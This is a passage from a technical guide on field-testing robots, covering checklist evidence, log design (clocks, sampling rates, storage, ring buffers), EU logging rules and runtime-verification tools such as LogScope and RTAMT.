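The robot teams described so far cite experience to justify their lists, but none compared runs that used the list with similar runs that did not. A team could do this with fairly little effort by planting faults, such as an outdated map or a loose cable, and counting how many the testers catch with and without the list.

Surgery has much better data on checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, and the operating team goes through it at the start of anesthesia, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room.

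The best-known results come from a 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues. *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel in hospitals* describes it as a prospective pilot study in eight hospitals in eight cities with varied economic circumstances. The researchers compared about 3,700 patients who had operations before the hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 who had them afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

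Complications in the study fell from 11% of patients to 7%, a drop of four percentage points, or 36% of the starting rate. Accounts of the study report this drop in different ways. *Surgical checklists* gives a fall of 36% in complications and 47% in deaths, while *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* puts the fall in major complications at about 4%.

Five years later, Urbach and colleagues published a much larger study from Ontario, Canada, and found no clear benefit. They used health records from 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations, to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The data were compatible with anything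 from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so a modest benefit is possible, but not one as large as that reported in 2009.

Part of this is explained by the higher death rate at the eight hospitals before the checklist, about twice Ontario's, which left more deaths for a checklist to prevent. The other likely reason is how people used it. The eight hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a study, in which local teams introduced it and researchers collected data on the results. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using one almost always, but a completed form does not prove that anyone did the checks. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* cites earlier studies in which teams knew about the checklist but used it incompletely, often because individual members, particularly senior doctors, resisted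 it.

Both studies compared results before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a control group of hospitals that did not use it. Anything else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. In the 2009 study, staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were measuring complications.

For robot testers, the argument about how people used the checklist matters most. A tester can easily tick a box marked "emergency stop" without doing the check, but skipping it is harder if the form asks for the measured time and the log has to contain a matching loss of motor power. These records let a reviewer find out whether the testers did the check, though they don't guarantee fewer accidents.

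### The Beijing robot

In August 2026, a humanoid robot at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. According to NDTV (2026), its remote-control connection "reportedly failed" during a demonstration. Several engineers tried to restrain the robot and appeared to have trouble switching it off.

The radio item on the plant robot's list would probably not have prevented this. It measures the link while the link is working, and the Beijing robot's link reportedly worked until the demonstration was under way. A link-loss test might have caught the problem. In this test, a person switches off the transmitter while the robot walks on the spot in a harness, and the robot has to come to a controlled stop within, say, one second, the delay Bu and colleagues chose for their trash barrels. The barrels could simply cut their motors, but a legged robot would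 collapse if it did that, so it should first sit or lie down.

The emergency stop also needs a second test. A button on a robot's back may work while the robot hangs upright in a harness but be out of reach when the robot is lying on it. The testers could lay the robot on its back, have it move its legs slowly, and see whether one person can stop it without getting kicked. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, claims that the staff in Beijing held the robot down instead of using an emergency stop, but it gives no source for this. The robot may have had no emergency stop, or the staff may have pressed it without effect.

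The press coverage is thinly sourced. NDTV reproduces a social media post that is itself hedged with "reportedly". Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) cites unnamed reports for the lost connection. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), which relies on a Chinese news portal's report about a visitor's video, describes the fall and the failed attempts to calm the robot but doesn't mention a lost connection.

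None of these outlets names the manufacturer or explains what software was controlling the robot, how it finally stopped, or whether anyone had tested it that morning. It is also unclear whether the radio link failed before the robot fell. The fall could have damaged the antenna. Balance software could also have kept trying to correct the robot's posture after the fall, which might look much the same even if the radio link was working. In that case the robot could have passed a link-loss test that morning and still thrashed in the afternoon, and only a working stop button would have helped. If the robot kept a log, the times of the last radio message and the first loss of balance would show which happened first.

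### Failures that nobody foresaw

The main limit of every checklist is that it covers only the failures its writers foresaw. Anyone who has read about the Beijing robot can add a link-loss test, but the robot's own testers would have had to imagine the failure before it happened.

This can catch even a well-prepared team, as it did in the CERBERUS final. Without telling the competitors, the organizers had added moving obstacles to the course, including a mechanism that closed an opening behind a robot. One walking robot found its route blocked. After a while, a watchdog in its software made it turn back, but the obstacle blocked that path too. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat, but he had no radio connection to that part of the course and did not realize that the robot was still working. It stayed there for the rest of the round. A second robot got stuck in the same way within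 radio range, and the supervisor freed it.

Losing radio contact was normal for these robots, which often explored out of range on purpose. It became serious only when a robot also could not retreat. A checklist mostly tests one thing at a time, and testing combinations quickly becomes impractical, since ten items have 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

A drone in the same final failed for a simpler reason, and it could have done so even in perfect working order. It was supposed to explore the upper part of a cave but flew up and explored the team's starting area instead, and a safety pilot had to land it. The team had no way to mark a three-dimensional space as off limits. The team also did not use an old software feature that would have made the drone pass through the course entrance before exploring.

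Teams can add an item after each surprise, and other researchers are invited to do the same with the public checklist. But the list gets longer, as happened with the first draft of the public checklist, and people are more likely to rush through a long list.

Testers also have no reason to look for some faults until they study a recording. One of the CERBERUS robots spent about 20 seconds caught on a scaffolding pole. When the team analysed the data after the competition, it found a varying delay of up to half a second between the program that planned the path and the one that followed it, so the robot had been acting on outdated plans. A check could easily measure that delay, but until then the team did not know it existed.

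## What a robot's log must record

To find a delay like the one in the CERBERUS robot, a reviewer needs to know when one program sent a path and when the other began to follow it. If either time is missing from the log, the reviewer can see that the robot got caught on a pole but not that there was a delay. Testers have to choose what to record before they know what will go wrong, and storage limits keep them from recording everything.

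### The Mars Science Laboratory's test logs

JPL built unusually thorough logs to test the software of the Mars Science Laboratory, a car-sized rover then due for launch in 2011. Groce, Havelund and Smith, in *From Scripts to Specifications*, divide the events in these logs into four categories. The plant robot could use the same ones:

| Category | Example from the rover | Example from the plant robot |
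|---|---|---|
| Command | Order to produce a file of drill data | Stop command |
| Event report, which the software issues when something happens | "Dispatched" and "completed" messages for that order | "Stop received" |
| State reading, taken periodically or when a value changes | Number of commands that have failed a validity check | Speed, battery level |
| Data product, the output of the work | The file of drill data | Photograph of a pressure gauge |

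A reviewer needs several of these categories at once because they can conflict. In Groce and colleagues' example log for the drill order, the software reports that it dispatched the order, the file arrives, and the software reports success. Between those two reports, however, the count of failed validity checks rises from 100 to 101, so someone who read only the event reports would miss the failure and pass the run.

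In the example, each event report also includes the number of the command that caused it, so a reviewer can match the two even if other commands were running. State readings have no such number, so if a counter changes shortly after two commands, the reviewer has to work out which one caused the change.

A single log often contained hundreds of thousands of events. When the testers fired the rover's pyrotechnic devices, the few relevant commands and responses were scattered among start-up messages, radio traffic, regular health reports and noise from faulty modules. JPL stored each log in its own database, which let engineers filter the events. It later built a program called LogScope to check the logs.

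### The same records on a ROS robot

The usual recording tool on a ROS robot is rosbag, which saves the messages on chosen topics, including commands, sensor readings and many of the robot's outputs. Programmers can also write text messages into their code, such as "no route found", which ROS collects on a separate topic. Diagnostic messages report on the hardware, such as a motor's temperature.

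A recording of topics may not include the robot's settings, because ROS keeps them in a store that programs can read without sending a message. The plant robot's testers should separately save a copy of all settings at the start of a run and log every later change. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees the robot pass 0.4 m from a worker may be unable to tell whether it violated its distance limit or somebody had changed the limit.

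In his work on humanoids, Calvert lists what an engineer needs for analysis after a run:

- recordings from the robot's sensors, ideally without any loss from compression
- the state and settings of the behavior software over time
- the variables of the program that controls the body
- the position of the body and limbs over time

A reviewer can use the log to follow a failure from one program to the next. Suppose the plant robot steps on a hose. The camera recording shows whether the hose was visible, the behavior software's state shows whether the robot was trying to avoid it, and the controller's variables show where the foot was supposed to land. If the foot landed somewhere else, the reviewer can look for the fault in the leg.

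Calvert also wants software that lets an engineer scrub through the data with a slider, see the robot in 3D and plot any variable. He wants this because supervising a live robot is stressful and takes up the operator's attention. These are design goals from an experienced developer, and he does not compare how many faults engineers find with and without such a log.

If the plant robot's person detector misses a worker, the programmers can repair it and replay the recorded camera messages to see whether it now finds the worker. Replay works less well for testing a route planner. If the repaired planner turns left where the old one turned right, the recorded images will still show the view to the right.

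### Guidelines for making a robot observable

A recorder can save only what the robot's programs make available. *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) gives 20 guidelines for preparing and running tests, eight for developers and 12 for testers. One of the developer guidelines is to provide a way to log and filter data, because testers may not have the source code or know which events matter.

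Developers can record what a program does by adding logging instructions to it or by running a separate program that listens to its messages. Listening misses anything the program does not publish. If the plant robot's planner compares three routes and publishes only the chosen one, the log will not show why it rejected the other two. The programmer has to make the planner publish the routes' scores as well.

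Under other guidelines, developers should give each program a single job, let testers query its state, and keep events in a consistent time order. Testers should record exploratory field runs so they can replay them, and analyze the data after a failed test.

Caldas and colleagues drew the guidelines from published research and a search of 1,088 code repositories, then asked developers and testers for their opinions. Most of the 55 respondents considered the guidelines useful, but their opinions do not show that teams who follow them find more faults. The answers also did not confirm that three of the guidelines applied to the respondents' own projects. One of the three was about security and privacy, which some academics considered irrelevant because they handled little sensitive data. The plant robot's log would contain hours of video of people at work, so its testers could not dismiss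 the guideline for that reason.

### Clocks and late events

The plant robot's restart checklist allows a difference of 0.01 s between the robot's clock and the console's, but includes only one measurement of it. If the clocks drift apart by 20 microseconds per second, the difference grows by another 0.01 s in a little over eight minutes. The computers therefore have to keep correcting their clocks during the run, usually over the network.

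Clock corrections can also introduce errors. One respondent to Caldas and colleagues warned that the Network Time Protocol (NTP), a common way of synchronizing clocks, occasionally makes a clock jump by a large amount. If the plant robot's clock jumps back by 0.2 s while the robot is braking, a stop that took 0.60 s is logged as taking 0.40 s, and the robot passes a test it should have failed.

A log can guard against this with a second time stamp from a monotonic clock, which only counts forward. Reviewers would use the monotonic clock to measure durations on one computer, and the ordinary clock to compare the timing of events on different computers. The monotonic clock typically resets to zero when the computer restarts, so the log should also record each restart and its cause.

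Software can also correct for a known difference between clocks. In Calvert's system, an operator can edit the humanoid's behavior while the robot is running it. When the operator's side and the robot's side hold different values for the same setting, the software corrects for the clock offset and then keeps the more recent value.

Even with perfect clocks, events can reach the log in the wrong order. The Mars rover's software gave different kinds of data different priorities, so later events often reached the ground before earlier ones. JPL's logging program sorted events by the time they happened on the spacecraft. Commands came from the ground and had no spacecraft time, so the program used the time at which the spacecraft reported dispatching them.

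Very rarely, an effect still appeared in the log before its cause. This happened because the software could stamp a reading with the time it began a pass over all the state readings, even though it stored the value later. Suppose a pass begins at 10.00 s, a command switches on a heater at 10.02 s, and the software reads the heater at 10.05 s. The log then shows the heater on at 10.00 s, before the command.

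To avoid this on the plant robot, the sensor programs should stamp each reading with the time it was measured, and the recorder should add the time it received the message. The difference between the two times is the age of the data on arrival. Numbering the messages on each topic also helps, because a jump from 511 to 514 shows that two are missing. Without numbers, a reviewer could mistake lost messages for a period when none were sent.

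### Sampling rate and storage

The sampling rate limits how precisely a log can time an event. The plant robot, for example, stopped in 0.43 s. If its log records speed only every 0.1 s, the first reading below 0.05 m/s could come as late as 0.53 s after the command, and a robot that passed would seem to have failed. At 1,000 readings a second, the error is at most 0.001 s.

Slow sampling can also hide a movement completely. If a knee trembles 100 times a second and the log records 100 readings a second, each reading falls at the same point in the tremor, so the knee appears still. To capture the tremor, the log needs more than 200 readings a second.

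High rates are affordable for joints but not for video. Assume that the plant robot logs three values for each of its 12 joints, such as angle, speed and torque, and that each takes up 8 bytes. At 1,000 readings a second, this comes to

12 × 3 × 8 × 1,000 = 288,000 bytes a second, or about 1 GB an hour.

A color picture of 1280 by 720 pixels has three bytes per pixel. At 30 pictures a second, uncompressed video takes

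1280 × 720 × 3 × 30 = 82,944,000 bytes a second, or about 299 GB an hour.

One camera therefore produces as much data as 288 such sets of joints. The restart checklist assumed a recording rate of 20 megabytes a second, or 72 GB for an hour-long run, so the full video alone would take up four times the available space. Thinning the video to five pictures a second solves this:

| Record | Everything (GB an hour) | Thinned log (GB an hour) |
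|---|---|---|
| Video, 30 or 5 pictures a second | 298.6 | 49.8 |
| Laser scans, 10 a second, each with 30,000 points of 16 bytes | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Joints, 1,000 readings a second | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Commands, events, settings and other messages | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Total | 320.8 | 72.0 |

The pictures are now 0.2 s apart, and a worker walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.28 m between them. That gap may be too large to show how close the worker came to the robot. Recording fewer joint readings instead would save almost no space. The testers should also keep every command and event, since these take up little space and a reviewer needs them to interpret the rest of the log.

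The alternative is to compress the video. A lossy format could keep all 30 pictures at 1 megabyte a second, or about 3.6 GB an hour, but it would discard fine detail, and the person detector might respond differently to the compressed pictures on replay. This is a good reason to prefer lossless recordings, as Calvert does. However, even if lossless compression halved the size of the video, it would still need 149 GB an hour.

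### Ring buffers and crashes

The testers can keep some full-quality video by using a ring buffer, a fixed amount of memory in which new data overwrite the oldest. The plant robot could continuously hold its last 30 s of uncompressed video in about 2.5 GB of working memory. When an important event such as a stop command or a fall occurs, the recorder saves those 30 s and the 30 s that follow. Each one-minute clip is about 5 GB. Compressing the continuous video to 3.6 GB an hour leaves room for nine clips in the 72 GB.

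The weakness is that someone has to decide in advance which events trigger a save. A fall is an obvious choice, but a robot that takes a strange route without falling would not trigger one, and the full-quality pictures are lost half a minute later. The compressed video still covers the whole run, and a button on the console would let testers save a clip whenever something looks odd.

A ring buffer in working memory is lost if the computer loses power. Data that a program has written to a file may be lost too, because operating systems often hold them in memory for several seconds before they reach the disk. If a robot logs 20 megabytes a second, a five-second delay puts the last 100 megabytes before the crash at risk.

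Saving all data immediately could slow the robot down. A reasonable compromise is to save commands, events and joint readings immediately and let the video lag behind. The recorder can also divide the log into short sections that are readable on their own, so that a crash damages only the last one. Where the log is stored also matters, as JPL found when much of Spirit's diagnostic data was in the flash memory that the rover could not use.

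### How recording can change a run

If the recorder runs on the robot's own computer, it competes with the other programs for the processor and the disk, and it may delay them. The plant robot that stops in 0.43 s has 0.07 s to spare, so it fails the test if recording adds 0.08 s. If its builders then remove the recorder before release, the robot goes into service with timing that nobody has tested. They also lose a tool they may need later, such as the trace facility that helped JPL find a fault in its Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997.

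Caldas and colleagues advise testers to measure how fast the robot normally runs, compare this with how fast it has to run, and let recording slow it by no more than the difference. If there is hardly any difference, the team has to record less or change the design.

In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) delayed messages in simulations of Husky, a wheeled research vehicle. They held each message on selected topics for a fixed time between about 4 ms and 1 s before passing it on. Husky had to visit a series of points and return to the start. On all ten missions, its average miss distance was greater in the runs with delays.

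The largest effect reported in detail came from delaying messages about odometry, the vehicle's running estimate of its own movement. On the first mission, Husky normally missed the points by an average of 1.19 m. With the delay, it missed them by about 6.8 m.

The miss was practically the same with a delay of 4 ms as with a full second. If the delay caused the error, a delay 256 times as long should have made it worse. The cause may instead have been the interception, which renamed the topic and put an extra program between sender and receiver. Katz and colleagues compared these runs with an unmodified Husky, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Runs with the extra program but no added delay could have separated them.

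Their tool for counting a program's low-level operations made a simple Linux command take 186 times as long, but it did not measurably lengthen runs of ArduPilot, an autopilot program for drones and other vehicles. Robot software spends a lot of time waiting for sensors and motors, and the tool could run during those pauses. A few messages could still have been late without changing the total time, though, and a robot whose processor is busy with a large neural network has fewer pauses.

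These experiments are four years old and ran entirely in simulation, and the Husky runs used artificial delays instead of a real recorder. The plant robot's testers would have to measure the effect on their own machine. They could command 20 stops with the recorder on and 20 with it off, but they would need another way to time the stops when the recorder is off.

### Evidence from outside the robot

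A camera on a tripod could time those stops. It could also reveal errors that the log cannot, because a log, like a self-test, relies on the robot's own sensors and programs. If the plant robot's laser scanner places everything 10 cm too far away, the robot can pass a worker at 0.45 m while the log shows 0.55 m.

The outside camera needs a view of marks at known positions on the floor, and its clock has to match the robot's. A simple way to match them is to have the robot switch on a lamp and log the time, then find the first picture in which the lamp is lit. At 30 a second, pictures are 0.033 s apart, which is good enough for a stop in 0.43 s but not for one in 0.49 s. At 240 a second, the gap is about 0.004 s.

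A simulator provides an outside view of the vehicle because it tracks the vehicle's true position. Katz and colleagues used the simulated physical location to decide whether each ArduPilot run had passed.

Caldas and colleagues describe the Robotic Black Box, a recording program inspired by aircraft flight recorders. It runs in isolation from the robot's other programs and stores data from several sources in a searchable database. If it has its own computer and battery, it can preserve the record when the robot's main computer crashes. However, it receives the same messages, so it would also store the wrong distance of 0.55 m.

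The recorder needs its own sensor to show when the robot's reports are wrong. For the emergency stop, this could be a meter on the motors' power supply. If the log contains "motors off" while the meter still shows a current, the reviewer knows that the button did not work.

### Logging duties in European law

European law will require some robots to keep logs, but these duties generally begin when a robot goes on sale or into service. They also require much less information than a good test log contains.

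The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 under its corrected text. It requires machines to keep a log of interventions and of new versions of their safety software for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behavior, such as those that learn, must also be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. Authorities can ask for the records to check that a machine complies. A draft standard on protecting machinery against corruption, summarized in iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers the design of such logs.

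The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and their providers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply directly to certain AI safety components in machinery, but an amending law changed this. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the law entered into force.

The European Commission now has to write the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including those on logs, into the Machinery Regulation. The new rules should apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. For the uses on the AI Act's own high-risk list, which include some kinds of biometric identification,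 the Act's rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act normally imposes its logging duties on a prototype in the test phase. The Machinery Regulation covers machines that a company makes available on the market or puts into service, and its logging periods start only after that. The AI Act exempts testing and development before release, but not tests in real-world conditions.

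These logging rules therefore don't apply while the plant robot is being tested in its builder's test hall. It is less clear whether they apply during a trial at a customer's plant, because an authority could decide that a robot doing the plant's regular inspections is already in service, even if the builder calls the work a test. The builder still has to add the required logging functions before the sale, because the finished robot must have them and somebody has to test them first.

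## Checking a log against written requirements

A reviewer can check one stop of the plant robot by hand by subtracting two time stamps. But a week of testing may include several hundred stops, and finding each one in the logs takes far longer than the subtraction. In runtime verification, people write the requirement as a formula, and a program called a monitor goes through the log and reports whether the run met it.

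In *An Entry Point for Formal Methods*, Barringer, Groce and colleagues (2010) contrast checking a log, a form of runtime verification, with proving a system correct. A proof has to cover every run the system could produce, which is rarely practical for a complex machine. Runtime verification is much easier because it covers only the run in the log, but a pass applies only to that run.

They also recommend wording requirements in terms of events and making the software log those events. For example, the plant robot has to stay at least 0.5 m from people. If its log contains only raw laser scans, a monitor can't check this requirement until someone adds the calculated distance to the nearest person to the log.

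### From a requirement to a verdict

Ordinary logic has "and", "or", "not" and "if... then". Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds words for time. "Always", written G for "globally", means that a condition holds from now on. "Eventually", written F for "finally", means that it holds now or at some later moment. "Until", written U, means that one condition holds up to the moment when another comes true. Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL with measured values and time limits, both of which the stop requirement needs:

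G (stop → F[0, 0.5] (speed < 0.05))

In words, whenever a stop command arrives, the speed must be below 0.05 m/s at some moment in the next 0.5 s. The other two requirements are G (distance ≥ 0.5) and (battery ≥ 20) U docked. A monitor can reach three verdicts on each:

| Requirement | Pass | Violation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Speed falls below 0.05 m/s within 0.5 s of every stop command | 0.5 s go by without such a reading | Log ends less than 0.5 s after a command, with the robot still moving |
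| Distance | Run ends without a reading under 0.5 m | First reading under 0.5 m | Log breaks off before the run ends |
| Docking | Robot docks with at least 20% charge | Charge falls under 20% first | Log ends with the robot away from its dock and at least 20% charge left |

In the earlier example, the stop command arrives at 41.20 s. The monitor sets a deadline of 41.70 s and checks for a speed below 0.05 m/s. If it finds one at 41.63 s, it goes back to waiting for the next command. If it finds none by the deadline, it reports a violation and prints the trace, the list of events that led to it. Here the trace would be the command and the speed readings up to 41.70 s, so the reviewer knows where in the log to start. If the log ends at 41.50 s with the robot at 0.2 m/s, the monitor should give no verdict, because the robot might still have stopped in time.

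### How JPL's testers came to check finished logs

Groce and colleagues describe how a team of about ten engineers testing the Mars Science Laboratory's software used two other methods before turning to formulas.

Originally, each test was a script that sent a command and waited for the rover's data to show the effect. The script for the drill command recorded several counters, sent the command, and paused until an engineer saw the replies on a screen and pressed Enter. It then waited up to 60 seconds for each of two values, compared two failure counters with their earlier values, and waited for the drill file.

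This was slow and could give the wrong answer. When the script read a failure counter, it got the last value that had reached the ground, however old. If the new value was still on its way, the script compared the old value with itself and found no failure.

The second method was a registry, a list of events that had to happen and events that must not. A script could send a command, add the relevant events to the list and carry on with the test, while the test software checked the list at every step. Tests ran much faster because nobody had to press Enter.

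The registry's developers expected many questions and bug reports but received hardly any. They found out why while tidying up their code, when they wrote a program to count how often the engineers' scripts called each function. The scripts called only three of the registry's functions more than twice and left more than half of them unused.

The main problem was that events reached the ground out of order, so a script could match a command with the reply to a different one. Engineers still had to add long delays, and the right length changed with each software release. It was also unclear whether a time limit referred to test time or spacecraft time, which matters when a simulation runs six times faster than real time. The scripts became hard to read because they mixed commands with checks. Several scripts also contained slightly different versions of the same rule.

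Engineers had begun writing their own programs to analyze the data after a test. Groce and colleagues suspect that nobody complained about the registry because each engineer assumed it worked for the others.

The third method came from a test engineer's sketch, which listed the events that should and should not follow the drill command. Researchers at JPL turned the sketch into a language and a checking program, both called LogScope. The test script now only sends commands. After the run, one program sorts the complete log and LogScope compares it with the specification. Waiting for all the data avoids most of the confusion about the order of events, and engineers can apply the same specification to any log, including one from a test run by hand.

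### A LogScope pattern

Barringer and colleagues give a pattern that applies to every command to the flight software. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

command(x, y) ⇒ { dispatched(x, y), [ success(x, y), not success(x, y) ], not dispatch failure(x, y), not failure(x, y) }

The part before the arrow is the trigger, a command with the name x and the number y. LogScope takes both values from the log, so a success report for command 8 does not count for command 7. Items in curly brackets may appear in any order, while those in square brackets must appear in the order shown. After each command, the log must therefore contain a dispatch report, exactly one success report, and no report of either kind of failure.

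The drill log described earlier, in which the software reports success although a validity check has failed, meets all these conditions. Groce and colleagues catch the problem with a second pattern that applies only to the drill order. It requires the right command code, a rise of one in a particular counter, and the drill file, in that sequence, and it forbids any change in the two failure counters. LogScope finds two violations, because a failure counter rose and the counter that should have risen did not. For the first, it prints only the drill order and the forbidden change, which are two of the six events in the example, and such a short trace reduces the reading much more in a full-length log.

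The researchers left "always", "eventually" and "until" out of the pattern language because they did not consider them "engineer-friendly". The engineers then asked for a way to limit how long a pattern applies, usually until the next command. At that limit or at the end of the log, LogScope reports any required event that is still missing as a violation. It has no separate verdict for a log that breaks off early, so such a log can cause a false alarm.

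In LogScope's first trial, the researchers checked commands sent in random groups of 400 and found a previously unknown fault that sometimes made the software report the same success twice. A test engineer then generated hundreds of specifications for the power module, and the checks revealed several faults in that module and the command module. The engineers responsible for file transfers and pyrotechnic devices also replaced their scripts with LogScope specifications.

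Writing patterns for individual commands was laborious, so the researchers added a way to learn them. An engineer runs a test, confirms that the run was good, and has LogScope turn the log into a specification for later runs. If the engineer overlooks a fault in the first run, the specification will require later runs to repeat it.

JPL gave LogScope an award for improving productivity and quality. Groce and colleagues say managers were interested in using it on other projects, but they give no figures for hours saved. The first trial repeated an older scripted test with a more thorough specification, so the additional rules may have contributed more than the language to finding the new fault. Barringer and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed library for an ordinary programming language might have brought the same benefits.

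### How narrowly a run passes

A robot that stops just in time and one that stops with plenty to spare both get a pass from LogScope. With signal temporal logic, a monitor can also calculate a robustness value, the margin by which a run meets or misses a requirement. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, set out the rules for this calculation, which are fairly simple:

- For a limit such as speed < 0.05, the margin is 0.05 minus the speed. It is negative if the robot is too fast.
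- "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its time window, because one good moment is enough.
- "Always" takes the smallest, because one bad moment breaks the rule.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

For a single stop, the robustness value is therefore the largest value of 0.05 − speed in the first 0.5 s. The table below applies this to two invented stops of the plant robot, with speeds and margins in m/s:

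| Time after the command (s) | Speed, run A | Margin, run A | Speed, run B | Margin, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.60 | −0.55 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | −0.36 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | **+0.01** | 0.07 | **−0.02** |

Run A passes by 0.01 m/s and run B fails by 0.02 m/s.

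Run A passes only because of its last reading. A clock error of 0.01 s could move that reading to 0.51 s, outside the window. The best remaining speed would then be 0.06 m/s, and the run would fail by 0.01 m/s. The restart checklist allows a clock error of that size, so a reviewer should treat run A as undecided. An error of 0.01 m/s in the speed measurement would have much the same effect.

Margins are useful even when every run passes. If the smallest margin falls from 0.03 to 0.02 to 0.01 m/s over three software versions, the testers can look at the brakes before the robot fails a test.

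Comparing margins in different units can be misleading. Suppose the plant robot's closest approach to a worker in run A was 0.55 m, which is 0.05 m more than the limit. If the testers join the two requirements with "and", the monitor uses the smaller number, 0.01, and the robot appears to have come closer to breaking the stop requirement. But as a fraction of each limit, the speed margin of 0.01 m/s is 20% and the distance margin is only 10%, so the robot came closer to breaking the distance requirement.

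A program can also use the robustness value to search for failures, a method engineers call falsification. Yamaguchi and colleagues demonstrated this on a computer model of an aircraft's elevators, the control surfaces on its tail, which had to follow the pilot's commands. They first ran 16 simulations with commands of different sizes and frequencies to see which brought the system closest to failure. Then an optimization program tried one input after another, looking for smaller margins, until the requirement failed. A search that finds no failure does not prove that the system is safe, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of formal methods for robots with learned controllers.

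### Current tools for robots

RTAMT, the program that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe, can check a finished log or read a robot's ROS topics during a run. When a formula refers to a future time, a live check can't give a result until that time has passed, so the result for a stop may come half a second after the command.

They tested it on a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. One rule prohibited collisions, and three more covered perception, planning and control. They planted a fault that made the planner issue wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planning rule's margin fell below zero before the collision rule's, and the perception and control rules were not broken, so an engineer would know to look at the planner first. The test covered one planted fault in a simulator, and two of the rules used the true positions of the robot and its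 surroundings, which a real robot's log would not contain.

In speed tests on a desktop computer, the slowest version of RTAMT needed about 0.5 ms per reading. The plant robot's joint data has 1,000 readings a second, so checking one hour of it against one rule would take about half an hour, which is fast enough for an overnight review.

*Predictive Varanus* (2026), by Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, describes a program of the same name that can sometimes reach a verdict before the decisive event. The program uses a model of every sequence of events that the robot's design allows, and rejects any event that does not fit the model. After each event that fits, it checks every way the run could still continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if the requirement is met in all of them, "violated" if it is met in none, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

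One example is a rover that measures radiation at five points in a simulated nuclear waste store. After a high reading, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. Over 27 runs, when the rover aborted a mission, the checking program had reported two events earlier that the mission could no longer succeed. On a normal mission, the program determined eight events before the end that the rover would cover all five points.

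The same ability could help with logs that end early. If the rover's recording stopped just after a high reading, an ordinary monitor could not determine whether the mission would have succeeded, but Predictive Varanus could. Its verdict would be based on the assumption that the rover kept behaving as the model describes, and the model does not include a broken wheel.

Computing time rises steeply with the size of the model. In a separate test on artificial models, prediction took about 0.2 ms per event for a model with ten states and more than 700 ms for one with 200. Preparing the largest model took over six minutes.

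*ROSMonitoring in Action* extends an older monitoring tool to ROS actions, which are long-running tasks that a program can track and cancel. ROS sends the messages about each task over five channels, and the tool uses the task's ID to group them. It can save the messages for later checking, or it can send them to a checking program during the run and block commands that break a rule.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) tested the monitor on a simulated Husky vehicle with an arm. The robot was allowed to start driving only with its arm in one of two compact positions, and it was not allowed to accept new arm movements or an order to open its gripper while driving. In one scenario, the robot carried a box, and a script ordered the gripper to open two meters into a five-meter drive. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor the order was rejected and the robot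 kept driving with the box in its gripper. The arm was always in a permitted position when a drive began, so these tests do not show whether the monitor would have stopped the robot from starting a drive with its arm extended.

A separate benchmark used very short computing jobs. A typical set of jobs took 6.5 times as long with monitoring, although in the simplest arrangement monitoring added only about 5 to 8 ms per job. That delay would hardly affect a drive across a plant. However, the benchmark's checking program approved everything without evaluating a rule, so a real check could take longer. Testers who only need a verdict after the run can avoid the delay by checking the saved log.

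### Passes that test nothing

If nobody sends the plant robot a stop command, it meets the stop requirement, because the formula only covers what happens after a command. The same happens if the formula refers to the channel "stop_cmd" while the robot uses "stop". The monitor never finds a trigger, so it reports a pass every day, even if the brakes are broken.

Such an empty pass can receive a high robustness value. Suppose the log records a stop command as 1 and no command as 0, and the formula counts any value of 0.5 or more as a command. "If stop, then slow down" means the same as "no stop, or slow down", so the monitor takes the larger of the two margins. With no command, the value stays 0.5 below the threshold throughout the run, and the run scores +0.5. Run A, in which the robot did stop, scored +0.01, so ranking the runs by margin would put the empty one at the top.

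RTAMT can separate the inputs in a formula from the outputs and calculate what Yamaguchi and colleagues call "input vacuity". The value is zero if the input tested the requirement, as in run A. It is 0.5 in the run without a command, so the reviewer can see that this run passed without testing the requirement.

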